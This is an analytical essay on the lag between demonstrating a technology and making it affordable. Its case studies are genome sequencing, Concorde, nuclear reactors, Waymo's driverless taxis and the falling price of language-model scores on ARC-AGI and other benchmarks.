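Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project sequenced about 100,000 patients with cancer or suspected rare diseases. It led to a permanent NHS service that routinely uses whole-genome sequencing for some of these conditions. Germany's national programme, genomDE, pays for roughly 300 cases a year at a university medical centre. Altbürger and colleagues found a cost of €7,611 per patient at that volume, so the programme's small scale helps keep its costs high.

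Many patients can have exome sequencing, a cheaper test that reads only the 1.5% of the genome that codes for proteins, where most known disease-causing variants lie. In a Canadian study of autism, exome sequencing cost C$1,655 per sample, compared with C$2,851 for whole-genome sequencing on the cheaper of two machines. Of the 113 original studies that McElwee and colleagues reviewed, 60 examined only human exomes and 22 only human genomes.

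Sequencing also often fails to produce a diagnosis. *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* describes a study of 7,775 patients from the British project, in which about 19% of the children with intellectual disability received a diagnosis. The study found no change in health-care costs from sequencing. For cancer, Dutch studies found that whole-genome sequencing was not worth its cost under their main assumptions, but could be if it became cheaper.

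| Buyer | Threshold | Year crossed | Lag from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large research projects | $100,000 per genome, NIH's 2004 target for studies of many people | 2009 | 9 years |
| Individual medical care, by NHGRI's 2004 target | $1,000 per genome | 2019 | 19 years |
| NHS, for some cancers and rare diseases | Worth paying the full cost of testing | By 2024 | At most 24 years |

The $1,000 target was a poor predictor of when hospitals would start buying genome sequencing. It covered only production costs, and a clinical genome still cost several times as much when the institute's centres reached the target. The NHS was willing to pay thousands of pounds per genome because the patients being sequenced were seriously ill and other tests had often failed to find the cause.

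Screening healthy people is harder to justify, because far fewer of them will learn anything useful. McElwee and colleagues found only five studies of the costs of screening pregnancies, newborns or healthy people. England is now testing such screening on newborns in its Generation Study.

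## Supersonic airliners and nuclear power, which worked but stayed expensive

Networked computers, flight simulators, solar panels and genome sequencing all became affordable to at least some of the people who wanted them. Histories of such successes show how long they took, but not how often a demonstrated technology fails to become affordable, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose engineers demonstrate 100 technologies and 30 become cheap within 40 years. A forecaster who studies only those 30 will find a success rate of 100% and underestimate the typical wait, because the other 70 are still expensive after 40 years.

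Cost records can have the same bias. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) includes nuclear power, but a product that sells only a handful of units leaves too few prices to form a trend. Concorde and nuclear power are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they cannot be used to estimate the missing failure rate. They can still show what keeps a working technology expensive and how early anyone could have noticed the problem.

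### Concorde

Britain and France jointly developed Concorde, an airliner that cruised at twice the speed of sound. It first flew on 2 March 1969, entered passenger service on 21 January 1976, and retired in 2003. Only 14 of the 20 built entered airline service.

Early British estimates put the cost of developing a supersonic airliner at $165 million to $265 million, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a 1980 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Concorde ended up costing $3.25 billion to develop, which includes some inflation. Sales forecasts ranged from 100 to 500 aircraft. By the first flight, 16 airlines held 74 options to buy, but most of them cancelled in 1972 and 1973. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought a total of nine for about $80 million each, and their governments gave them the rest of their Concordes.

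Concorde was expensive partly because shock waves add drag at supersonic speeds, and good design can reduce that drag but not eliminate it. In level flight an aircraft's lift equals its weight, so the ratio of lift to drag determines how much thrust it needs per tonne. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, puts this ratio at no more than about 9 for supersonic aircraft and about 20 for subsonic ones. A supersonic aircraft therefore needs at least 2.2 times as much thrust per tonne, and the extra fuel leaves less capacity for passengers.

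A full Concorde flew 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon, compared with 33.3 for the Boeing 707 and 46.4 for the larger Boeing 747. It burned about twice as much fuel per passenger-mile as the jets in service when its design began, and about three times as much as the ones it later competed with.

Fuel accounted for little of Concorde's fare, however. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. Concorde used about 220 gallons of fuel per seat on each crossing, compared with 74 for a 747. Even at $1 a gallon, more than airlines were paying that year, the extra fuel would have cost about $145 each way. Most of the other costs were high because each Concorde had few seats, the fleet was small, and there were few places it could fly.

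| Cost | Concorde | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per passenger | Three times that of a 747 | Physics |
| Share of take-off weight for passengers and cargo | About 6%, against 20% for a 747 | Physics |
| Development | About $200 million per production aircraft | Tiny production |
| Maintenance | About twice that of other airliners | Both |
| Flying time per aircraft | 2.6 hours a day at British Airways, against 7.5 expected | Few profitable routes |

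Building more aircraft would have solved the problem of development costs, since $3.25 billion spread over 250 aircraft is only $13 million each. But a Concorde cost about twice as much to buy as a 747 and had about a quarter of the seats, so each seat cost about eight times as much. Even if its speed had let it make twice as many trips, the purchase cost per seat per trip would still have been about four times as high.

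Sonic booms also helped keep production small. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which *Advice and Dissent*, a history of science advice in US politics, compares to the bow wave of a motor boat. People hear it as a boom all along the flight path. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and Concorde could fly at full speed only over oceans or the few countries that allowed it. Twenty aircraft amount to just over four doublings of production from the first one, far too few for Wright's law to lower costs much.

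The lag was at most eight years for rich or hurried passengers between Europe and New York, who filled up to 90% of the seats on the North Atlantic routes soon after supersonic service began. The fares never became affordable for most other travellers. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on its supersonic flights, but its fares never had to repay the cost of development.

### Supersonic travel in 2026

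The law is becoming less of an obstacle. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the 1973 ban with a noise standard (Maharishi, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). An executive order requires final standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, 2026). NASA built the experimental X-59 aircraft to test whether a long, thin shape can soften the boom. It had reached 95% of the speed of sound by early June (Tech Times, *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban*, 2026).

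The American start-up Boom Supersonic has flown a small test jet, the XB-1, faster than sound without its boom reaching the ground, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). This effect, called Mach cutoff, relies on the air bending the shock wave upwards and works only at speeds just above that of sound. Boom was aiming for 2029 with its airliner, Overture, but United Airlines' chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that "it's going to take longer", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

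Quieter supersonic aircraft could fly more routes, but they would still burn more fuel than subsonic ones. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, expects new supersonic aircraft to emit over three times as much carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre as subsonic aircraft. Other estimates of their fuel use range from five to nine times as much. Boom Supersonic objects that such studies compare its business-class seats with subsonic cabins that are mostly economy class. This is fair if Overture's passengers would otherwise fly business class, but it also implies that Boom is not offering other travellers an affordable flight.

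Boom plans to use the same engine core in Overture and in a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres. If the turbine sells well, data centres will pay for some of the engine's development, much as computer-game players paid for the graphics in cheap flight simulators.

### What reactors cost

Britain completed Calder Hall, the first full-scale nuclear power station, in 1956. It was on time and within budget, according to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), a history of British technology policy. Later reactors were often late or over budget. American plants begun after 1970 cost an average of 241% more than planned, excluding interest. Utilities never completed half of the more than 200 reactors they ordered after the first few, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group.

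Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated the cost of electricity leaving the plant at 99 American reactors in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*. They argued that anyone who predicts a cost far from the historical median should have to justify it. This advice is useful to forecasters because the industry's projections for new reactors were for designs that nobody had yet built.

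Construction costs also rose substantially in France, despite central planning, standard designs, stable regulation and fast construction. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler 2010) found that, after inflation, the reactors completed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per megawatt as those of 1974. Grubler called this negative learning, meaning that costs rise with experience. If the increase is spread over the growth of the French fleet from one reactor to 58, nearly six doublings, costs rose about 24% with each doubling, a learning rate of about −24%.

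That figure is probably too pessimistic. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used newly published costs from France's national auditor and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Later reactors still cost more than early ones, but costs fell as builders repeated a reactor of the same size and type, which a single learning rate for the whole fleet doesn't show.

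In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries. They used the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly and incurred no interest. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power and employed two of the three researchers, concludes that nothing about the technology makes rising costs inevitable. South Korea is good evidence for that, but it is one country, and the overnight cost leaves out much of the cost of delays.

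Recent projects show how large those delays can be:

| Project | Construction | Early estimate | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005–2023 | About €3 billion | About €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007–2024 | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion |
| Barakah, United Arab Emirates (four South Korean reactors) | 2012–2024 | $20 billion | At least $24 billion |
| V.C. Summer, United States (two reactors) | 2013–2017 | | Abandoned after $9 billion |
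| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2013–2024 | $14 billion | About $35 billion |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain (two reactors) | Since 2018 | £18 billion | £31–35 billion (estimate) |

The costs are in different years' prices and some include interest, so it is most useful to compare the two figures for each project. The South Korean builders came closest to their estimate.

### Why costs rose

Safety regulation, the most familiar explanation, fits some cases better than others. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and partly melted in 1979, costs and construction times rose sharply at unfinished American plants, as new rules forced builders to change work they had already done. But Florida's St. Lucie 2, also under construction in 1979, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The increase in France, where the rules were stable,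 is also hard to explain by regulation.

Custom design fits the international evidence better. Many American utilities ordered their own version of a plant, so builders had little chance to repeat their work. In South Korea, a single company designs, builds and runs all the reactors, and it began by importing proven foreign designs. France standardised too but later moved to larger and more complicated models, which fits Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's finding that learning occurred within each type.

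A loss of skills probably matters more for recent projects than for those of the 1970s, when American builders had plenty of work. Britain opened Sizewell B, its first reactor of American design, in 1995 and then completed no others, so suppliers and workers couldn't use what they had learned on a second one. Sizewell B cost £2 billion in 1987 prices, according to *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a post on the physicist's blog Soft Machines. The post adds that by the time Britain wanted reactors again, its government had too little expertise to be a good customer.

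Larger reactors were supposed to cut the cost per kilowatt, since doubling a plant's output does not double the concrete or the staff it needs. In the United States, though, they also took longer to build, which offset the saving. Plants that American utilities completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, while the same types of reactor routinely needed 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

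Slow construction is expensive because the owner pays interest for years before selling any electricity. If spending is even over T years and the interest rate is r, then

total cost / overnight cost = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 8% interest, financing adds 19% to a plant's overnight cost (its cost excluding interest) if construction takes 50 months, and 90% if it takes 175 months. A change of rules, an unfinished design or an inexperienced workforce can each add years to a project, and so increase the interest as well as the overnight cost.

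### Small units and large ones

The world had built about 600 reactors by 2010, just over nine doublings from the first. That was enough to cut costs by 87% at a 20% learning rate. But the reactors differed so much, and came from so many separate industries, that experience building one often helped little with the next.

Solar panels, by contrast, are small, and factories can make them almost identically. It takes about 2.5 million panels of 400 watts to match the capacity of one large reactor. A panel manufacturer can also try a change on one production line and drop it within weeks if it fails, while a reactor builder may wait ten years for the result. In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues compared energy technologies of many sizes and found that those with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates and spread faster. This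 is a correlation, and small products differ from large ones in other ways, such as how much regulation they face.

It also has clear exceptions. Coal plants are large and assembled on site, yet they became much cheaper to build in the decades before 1970. Wind turbines became cheaper as they grew. South Korea's reactors also became cheaper despite their size. Concorde did not, even though it was a standard product built in a factory. Repetition seems to matter more than size, though small things are much easier to build repeatedly.

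Companies such as Rolls-Royce hope to make nuclear construction more repeatable with small modular reactors, built largely in factories. By a common engineering rule, cost rises with output to the power of 0.6, so a reactor a quarter of the size costs 74% more per kilowatt. At a 20% learning rate, the sixth small reactor would match the cost per kilowatt of a large one, if the large one's cost stayed the same. At 10%, it would take about 38 small reactors. Forecasters do not know which rate to expect. The US government laboratory NLR applies a single learning rate to its cost projections and is working on a more detailed estimate of what repeated construction would save.

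### What people could have known

Concorde's main problems were visible before Britain and France signed the treaty to build it in November 1962. Late-1950s estimates put the operating cost of a supersonic flight between London and New York at five times that of existing jets. The British Treasury doubted in 1962 that the aircraft could compete. According to the newspaper report *Supersonic Planes*, the Swedish engineer Bo Lundberg warned that year that most passengers would rather save money than an hour or two, and that sonic booms would affect a strip of land up to 90 miles wide. Cosmic radiation also seemed to him an insurmountable obstacle, but it proved manageable.

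Americans had similar warnings about their own supersonic airliner, which Congress cancelled in 1971. Two FAA-sponsored studies found "no direct economic justification" for it. The agency went ahead anyway, while further studies raised the sales forecast from between 25 and 125 aircraft to more than 800. Boeing paid for the 747 itself but resisted paying even a quarter of the supersonic project's cost. A manufacturer's reluctance to risk its own money is a useful but not decisive warning, since solar power also needed public money for decades.

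Other experts were still confident in 1971, when the magazine Flight International called the sonic boom a minor issue and predicted a 15% return on investment, according to a later FlightGlobal account. Nobody could have known in 1962 that oil prices would soar in 1973, or that wide-body jets would make ordinary tickets much cheaper.

Nuclear power was harder to judge. Calder Hall's success gave reason for optimism, and the first commercial American reactors looked cheap because manufacturers sold them at fixed prices, often at a loss. The British government had better clues. In 1965 it chose a British design, the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), after the state bodies behind the design judged it cheaper than American alternatives. Kelsey found that officials suspected the comparison was biased and worried that the pressure vessel's design was essentially unfinished, but the electricity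 board refused to give the ministry's scientists the figures they needed. The first station, Dungeness B, was due in 1970 but wasn't completed until 1983, at more than twice the planned cost after adjusting for inflation.

The critics were also too optimistic about the alternative. In 1977 the economist David Henderson estimated that Concorde and the AGR had together lost the equivalent of £33 billion in 2023 prices. For his comparison with the AGR, he used a price for American reactors that implied Sizewell B would cost about £800 million. It eventually cost two and a half times as much. Few people knew about the rise in France's costs until Grubler reconstructed it from obscure public records in 2010, a decade after the country had finished its main building programme.

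## Driverless cars, from the 2007 Urban Challenge to paid rides

On 3 November 2007, six cars with nobody inside finished the Urban Challenge, a 52-mile race on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised it. The cars merged with moving traffic, took turns at junctions and parked. Nineteen years later, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells driverless taxi rides in about 15 American metropolitan areas, but there is no evidence that it makes a profit.

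### What the races demonstrated

The US Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA offered prizes to speed up the research. In its first race, in March 2004, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a desert course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. Urmson, Baker and colleagues explain in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) that these races had no moving obstacles.

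The 2007 race added traffic, and the 11 finalists, from 89 registered teams, shared the roads with 50 cars driven by people. Six finished, three of them without human intervention, according to Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet that Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors had fitted with 17 sensors. The main one was a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Boss's software combined the readings into a model of the road, predicted where other vehicles would go over the next few seconds, and picked the best of several paths that avoided a collision.

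The course was much easier to drive than a city. Speeds stayed below about 30 miles an hour, DARPA supplied a map of the roads, and officials could pause the cars. There were no pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or traffic jams. Even so, Boss's normal driving software got stuck 17 times, about once every three miles, and a backup program had to free it. Boss also made two unnecessary U-turns.

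The timeline could start earlier, since Brooks remembers a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. The 2007 race is a better demonstration because the cars were empty and had to deal with other traffic.

### Forecasts and what happened

After the race, Urmson and colleagues wrote that the remaining question about autonomous vehicles was "when and where can I get one?" Many executives later predicted dates for their arrival. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 of these predictions from around 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true by then. Brooks is a sceptic and chose the list himself, but he has also published and scored his own forecasts since 2018.

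| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: full autonomy | About 2018 | Not met |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | About 30 cars in 2025, each with a safety monitor |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | A similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
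| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | About 15 metropolitan areas in October 2026 |

Brooks does not accept that Waymo beat his dates, because remote workers sometimes help its cars, but he concedes that the San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he expected no earlier than 2032. For a passenger, that forecast was about eight years too pessimistic. His forecasts were easier to get right than the executives', since "not before 2028" remains correct if the predicted event never happens.

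### From the first empty seat to 15 cities

Google began its project in January 2009 with engineers from Stanford's racing team, and renamed it Waymo in 2016.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone on public roads in Austin, Texas |
| 2017 | Waymo tests cars near Phoenix without a safety driver, a person ready to take over |
| December 2018 | Waymo starts a taxi service around Phoenix, with safety drivers on many rides |
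| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides without safety drivers to the public there |
| June 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 metropolitan areas, with 3,871 cars |
| October 2026 | 15 metropolitan areas, with 4,000 to 4,500 cars |

The October figures are from *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The service is still concentrated in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but dozens in Denver.

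*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the California regulator's own count of rides. Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, but its rides for the whole quarter were 3% below the previous quarter.

Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The first target looks doubtful because Waymo would have to add about 4,000 cars in ten weeks, after adding at most about 600 between June and October.

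Other companies have had more trouble. General Motors' Cruise was an early leader in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, resumed at the end of July, and stopped again in November when California barred driverless cars from freeways.

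### Why cheap sensors were not enough

Google's first cars used a lidar that cost $75,000. By 2017 Waymo was making its own for about 90% less, and computers had also become much faster and cheaper. Hardware prices were probably not the main obstacle, because driverless taxis did not spread soon after those prices fell. In 2017 Waymo was only starting to test without safety drivers.

The cars had to become far more reliable, and reliability is expensive to prove. Suppose a car has a serious failure once every m miles on average, and failures occur independently. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−n/m). To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than once every m miles, testers need a run without failures long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

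n = m × ln(20) ≈ 3m

American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles. Driverless cars would therefore have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they are safer. Google's cars had driven just over a million miles by the end of 2015, after seven years. At that pace, covering 300 million miles would have taken about 2,000 years. Waymo's cars now drive 33 million miles every three months in California alone, so they could cover that distance in just over two years.

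Even this assumes the easy case, in which the car has no fatal crashes. If the car has half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, testers need about 1.2 billion miles, over which they would expect about six fatal crashes, compared with 12 for human drivers. After a major software change, it is also less clear how much testers can conclude from the earlier miles.

Boss drove about 1,900 miles in testing. Even if every mile had gone perfectly, this would have shown only that serious failures came less than once every 620 miles. Human drivers go more than 400 times as far between crashes that injure someone, and about 160,000 times as far between fatal ones. In 2008, Urmson and colleagues called validation "an unsolved problem" and warned that developers could build cars that passed a fixed set of tests but failed elsewhere.

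Failures also take longer to find as the car improves. If problems occur every 100 miles, engineers can find ten in a day with a few cars, but if they occur every 100,000 miles, finding ten takes about a million miles of driving. The remaining problems also vary. Brooks describes a Waymo car that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck while a nine-foot load stuck out of the back. He stood in the car's way because he feared it would injure the truck's driver. In January 2026 federal agencies opened investigations into Waymo cars that had illegally passed stopped school buses.

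The formula also assumes that cars fail independently, which is too optimistic because some failures affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The software could treat these as stop signs, but it sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city.

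### How the cars compare with human drivers

The most useful outside evidence is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Those rates imply about 64 Waymo crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 200. Chance alone could plausibly put Waymo's rate anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate.

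Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Austin has about a quarter as many Waymo cars as San Francisco, so its result is probably based on only a few crashes.

Waymo's own, larger comparison covers 271 million driverless miles. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%. Together these figures imply about 185 crashes with injuries instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

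These comparisons depend on the human benchmark, which should cover the same kinds of road, and Waymo chose the benchmark for its own study. Empty cars also complicate the comparisons. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger, so a crash on those miles could injure only people outside the car, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. This could explain part of the 82% difference, but probably not most of it, since Loupia reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car in any case.

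California's regulator counts any contact, however minor, and recorded 6.0 Waymo collisions per million miles in the same quarter, down from about 10 in the previous one. This rate is useful for tracking Waymo over time but not for comparing it with human drivers, who often don't report minor collisions.

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore strong for the places where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even if the cars had had no fatal crashes, their 271 million miles would be slightly short of the 300 million that the formula requires.

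### What a ride costs

Waymo does not publish the cost of a ride, so the estimate below is rough. It assumes that a car lasts four years and provides about 6,700 rides a year, based on 3,871 cars and 500,000 rides a week.

| Part of the cost | Basis | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $50,000, from Waymo's 2018 order for Jaguars | $1.90 |
| Sensors and computers | $100,000 per car (assumed) | $3.70 |
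| Remote staff | Four stops per 100 rides, at five minutes and $5 each (assumed) | $0.20 |
| Cleaning and small fixes | One $20 job per car per day (assumed) | $1.10 |
| Total | | $6.90 |

The total leaves out electricity, repairs, insurance and depots. A California car drives 8.2 miles for each 4.25-mile trip, which adds more to electricity and repair costs than the trip distance alone would. Hubbard suggests the fleet may be growing faster than demand, which would spread the cost of each car over fewer rides.

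The figure for remote staff is probably too low as well. In California a car stops for remote help about once every 200 miles, but Waymo must have enough people on duty to handle a power cut, not just an average day. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) adds that separate staff answer passengers' calls and that gig workers do jobs such as closing doors passengers leave open. Waymo pays the gig workers around $20 a time.

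An average fare of about $7 would cover these direct costs. Waymo can't count on faster service to justify charging more than an ordinary taxi, at least in San Francisco, where Brooks usually waited longer for a Waymo than for an Uber.

The largest costs do not depend on the number of rides. Waymo had about 2,500 employees in 2025. If each costs $300,000 a year, they add $29 to every ride at the mid-2026 volume, so the average fare would have to be about $36 to cover both. With five times as many rides, they would add only $6 per ride. Mapping is another fixed cost. With a detailed map, the software doesn't have to work out the shape of the road as it drives, but Waymo has to survey each city before it can earn anything there, and then keep the map up to date.

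Waymo was losing money in 2024, and Alphabet does not report its results separately. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, about $13 billion of it reportedly from Alphabet, and borrowed another $5 billion in September. At an average fare of $20, a service giving 500,000 rides a week would bring in only about $520 million a year. Investors are still funding Waymo's expansion, but much of the new money will buy cars, so the amount raised does not show how much Waymo is losing.

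### How long the lag was

| Buyer | Threshold | Year crossed | Lag from 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers in part of the Phoenix area | Worth the fare, with no safety driver | 2020 | 13 years |
| Taxi operators | Fares cover all costs, including development | No evidence of it by late 2026 | Probably over 19 years |
| Households | An affordable car that needs no supervision | Not by the end of 2025 | Over 18 years |

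Passengers' ability to buy driverless rides in 2020 depended on Alphabet's willingness to lose money, as university departments' early access to CSNET depended on a subsidy. The 13 years between the Urban Challenge and those rides include a long period when the technology could not yet do a taxi's job, since the 2007 cars had never dealt with a pedestrian or a traffic light. The lag for passengers was five years if counted from the 2015 ride in Austin, the first on a public road with no driver or escort.

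## Language models and the falling price of a fixed capability

In December 2024 an early version of o3, a language model from OpenAI, scored 87.5% on a test of 100 reasoning puzzles at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle. A year later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same test for $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Engineers call running a trained model inference, and developers charge for it by the million tokens, with one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). So

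cost per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. To compare models, researchers run them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and record the score and the total cost of the run. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score.

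### The puzzles that cost $4,560 each

ARC-AGI-1 is a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. People find most of the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 5% of them in 2024. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried an early version of o3 at two settings and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it used 170 times as many tokens and scored 87.5%.

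OpenAI never sold that version of o3, so nobody outside the company knows what it cost to run. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of a similar OpenAI product, and it has twice changed which product it uses for the estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per puzzle with 1,024 attempts | Fall to $11.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 2024 | About $3,000 | 260-fold |
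| Price of o1-pro, from March 2025 | About $34,000 | 2,900-fold |
| Price of o3-pro, from December 2025 | $4,560 | 390-fold |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) still quotes the original estimate. The o1-pro figure is scaled up from the $200 per puzzle given for the six-attempt run in a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). OpenAI's comparison matches the latest estimate, showing a roughly 390-fold fall according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

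How far the price fell also depends on the score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November 2025 at $0.49 per puzzle, 53 times less than o3's $26 eleven months earlier. The price fell much further at the higher score because o3 had reached it so inefficiently, at 170 times the cost for another 12 percentage points.

The early o3 may also have done better because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 released in April 2025 had no such direct training, and its best complete result was 53%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). But the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and given less computing power per puzzle, so the drop does not show how much the training helped.

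Specialised software could already solve most of the puzzles cheaply. By December 2024 a combination of low-cost programs from ARC Prize's own competition scored 81% on another hidden set. In 2025 it became cheap to solve them with a general-purpose model. A good score may still partly reflect training on similar puzzles. Kaliaperumal (2026) points out in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, roughly quadrupled the record on a later ARC test but only tied with two rivals on Witness, a separate set of puzzles.

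A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. The released o3 scored 2.9% on it at $2.52 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 52.9% that December, and ARC Prize's *Results* show GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

Those results do not include costs, but the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, sets an upper limit. In July 2026 it scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2. It can handle at most a million tokens at a time, and DeepSeek charged no more than $0.28 per million, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*. Ten attempts of maximum length would therefore cost at most $2.80. On that basis, the price of matching the early o3's best score fell at least 1,600-fold in 19 months. On ARC-AGI-2, a score of 61% now cost about as much as a score of 3% had in April 2025.

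ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. If that is the threshold for affordability, a score of 75% became affordable at most 11 months after December 2024, and a score of 88% at most 19 months after. The shortest wait for solar cells was four years, for satellite builders. However, nobody needs to buy solutions to these puzzles, and work that customers do pay for may take longer to become affordable.

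### How fast prices fall across many models

One benchmark could be unusual, so several groups have measured the price decline more systematically. Their estimates range from about 3-fold to 900-fold a year.

Epoch AI, an American research group, used six benchmarks and prices up to February 2025. For each milestone, such as the score of OpenAI's GPT-4, its researchers listed the models that matched it at successively lower prices per token. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. These are the models for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

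| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI's trend line falls 40-fold a year, while the actual prices fell 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts above the first price and ends below the last. Almost all of the fall happened in the first 14 months. A forecaster who extended the line from May 2024 would have expected the price to drop about ninefold by December, but it fell by 8%.

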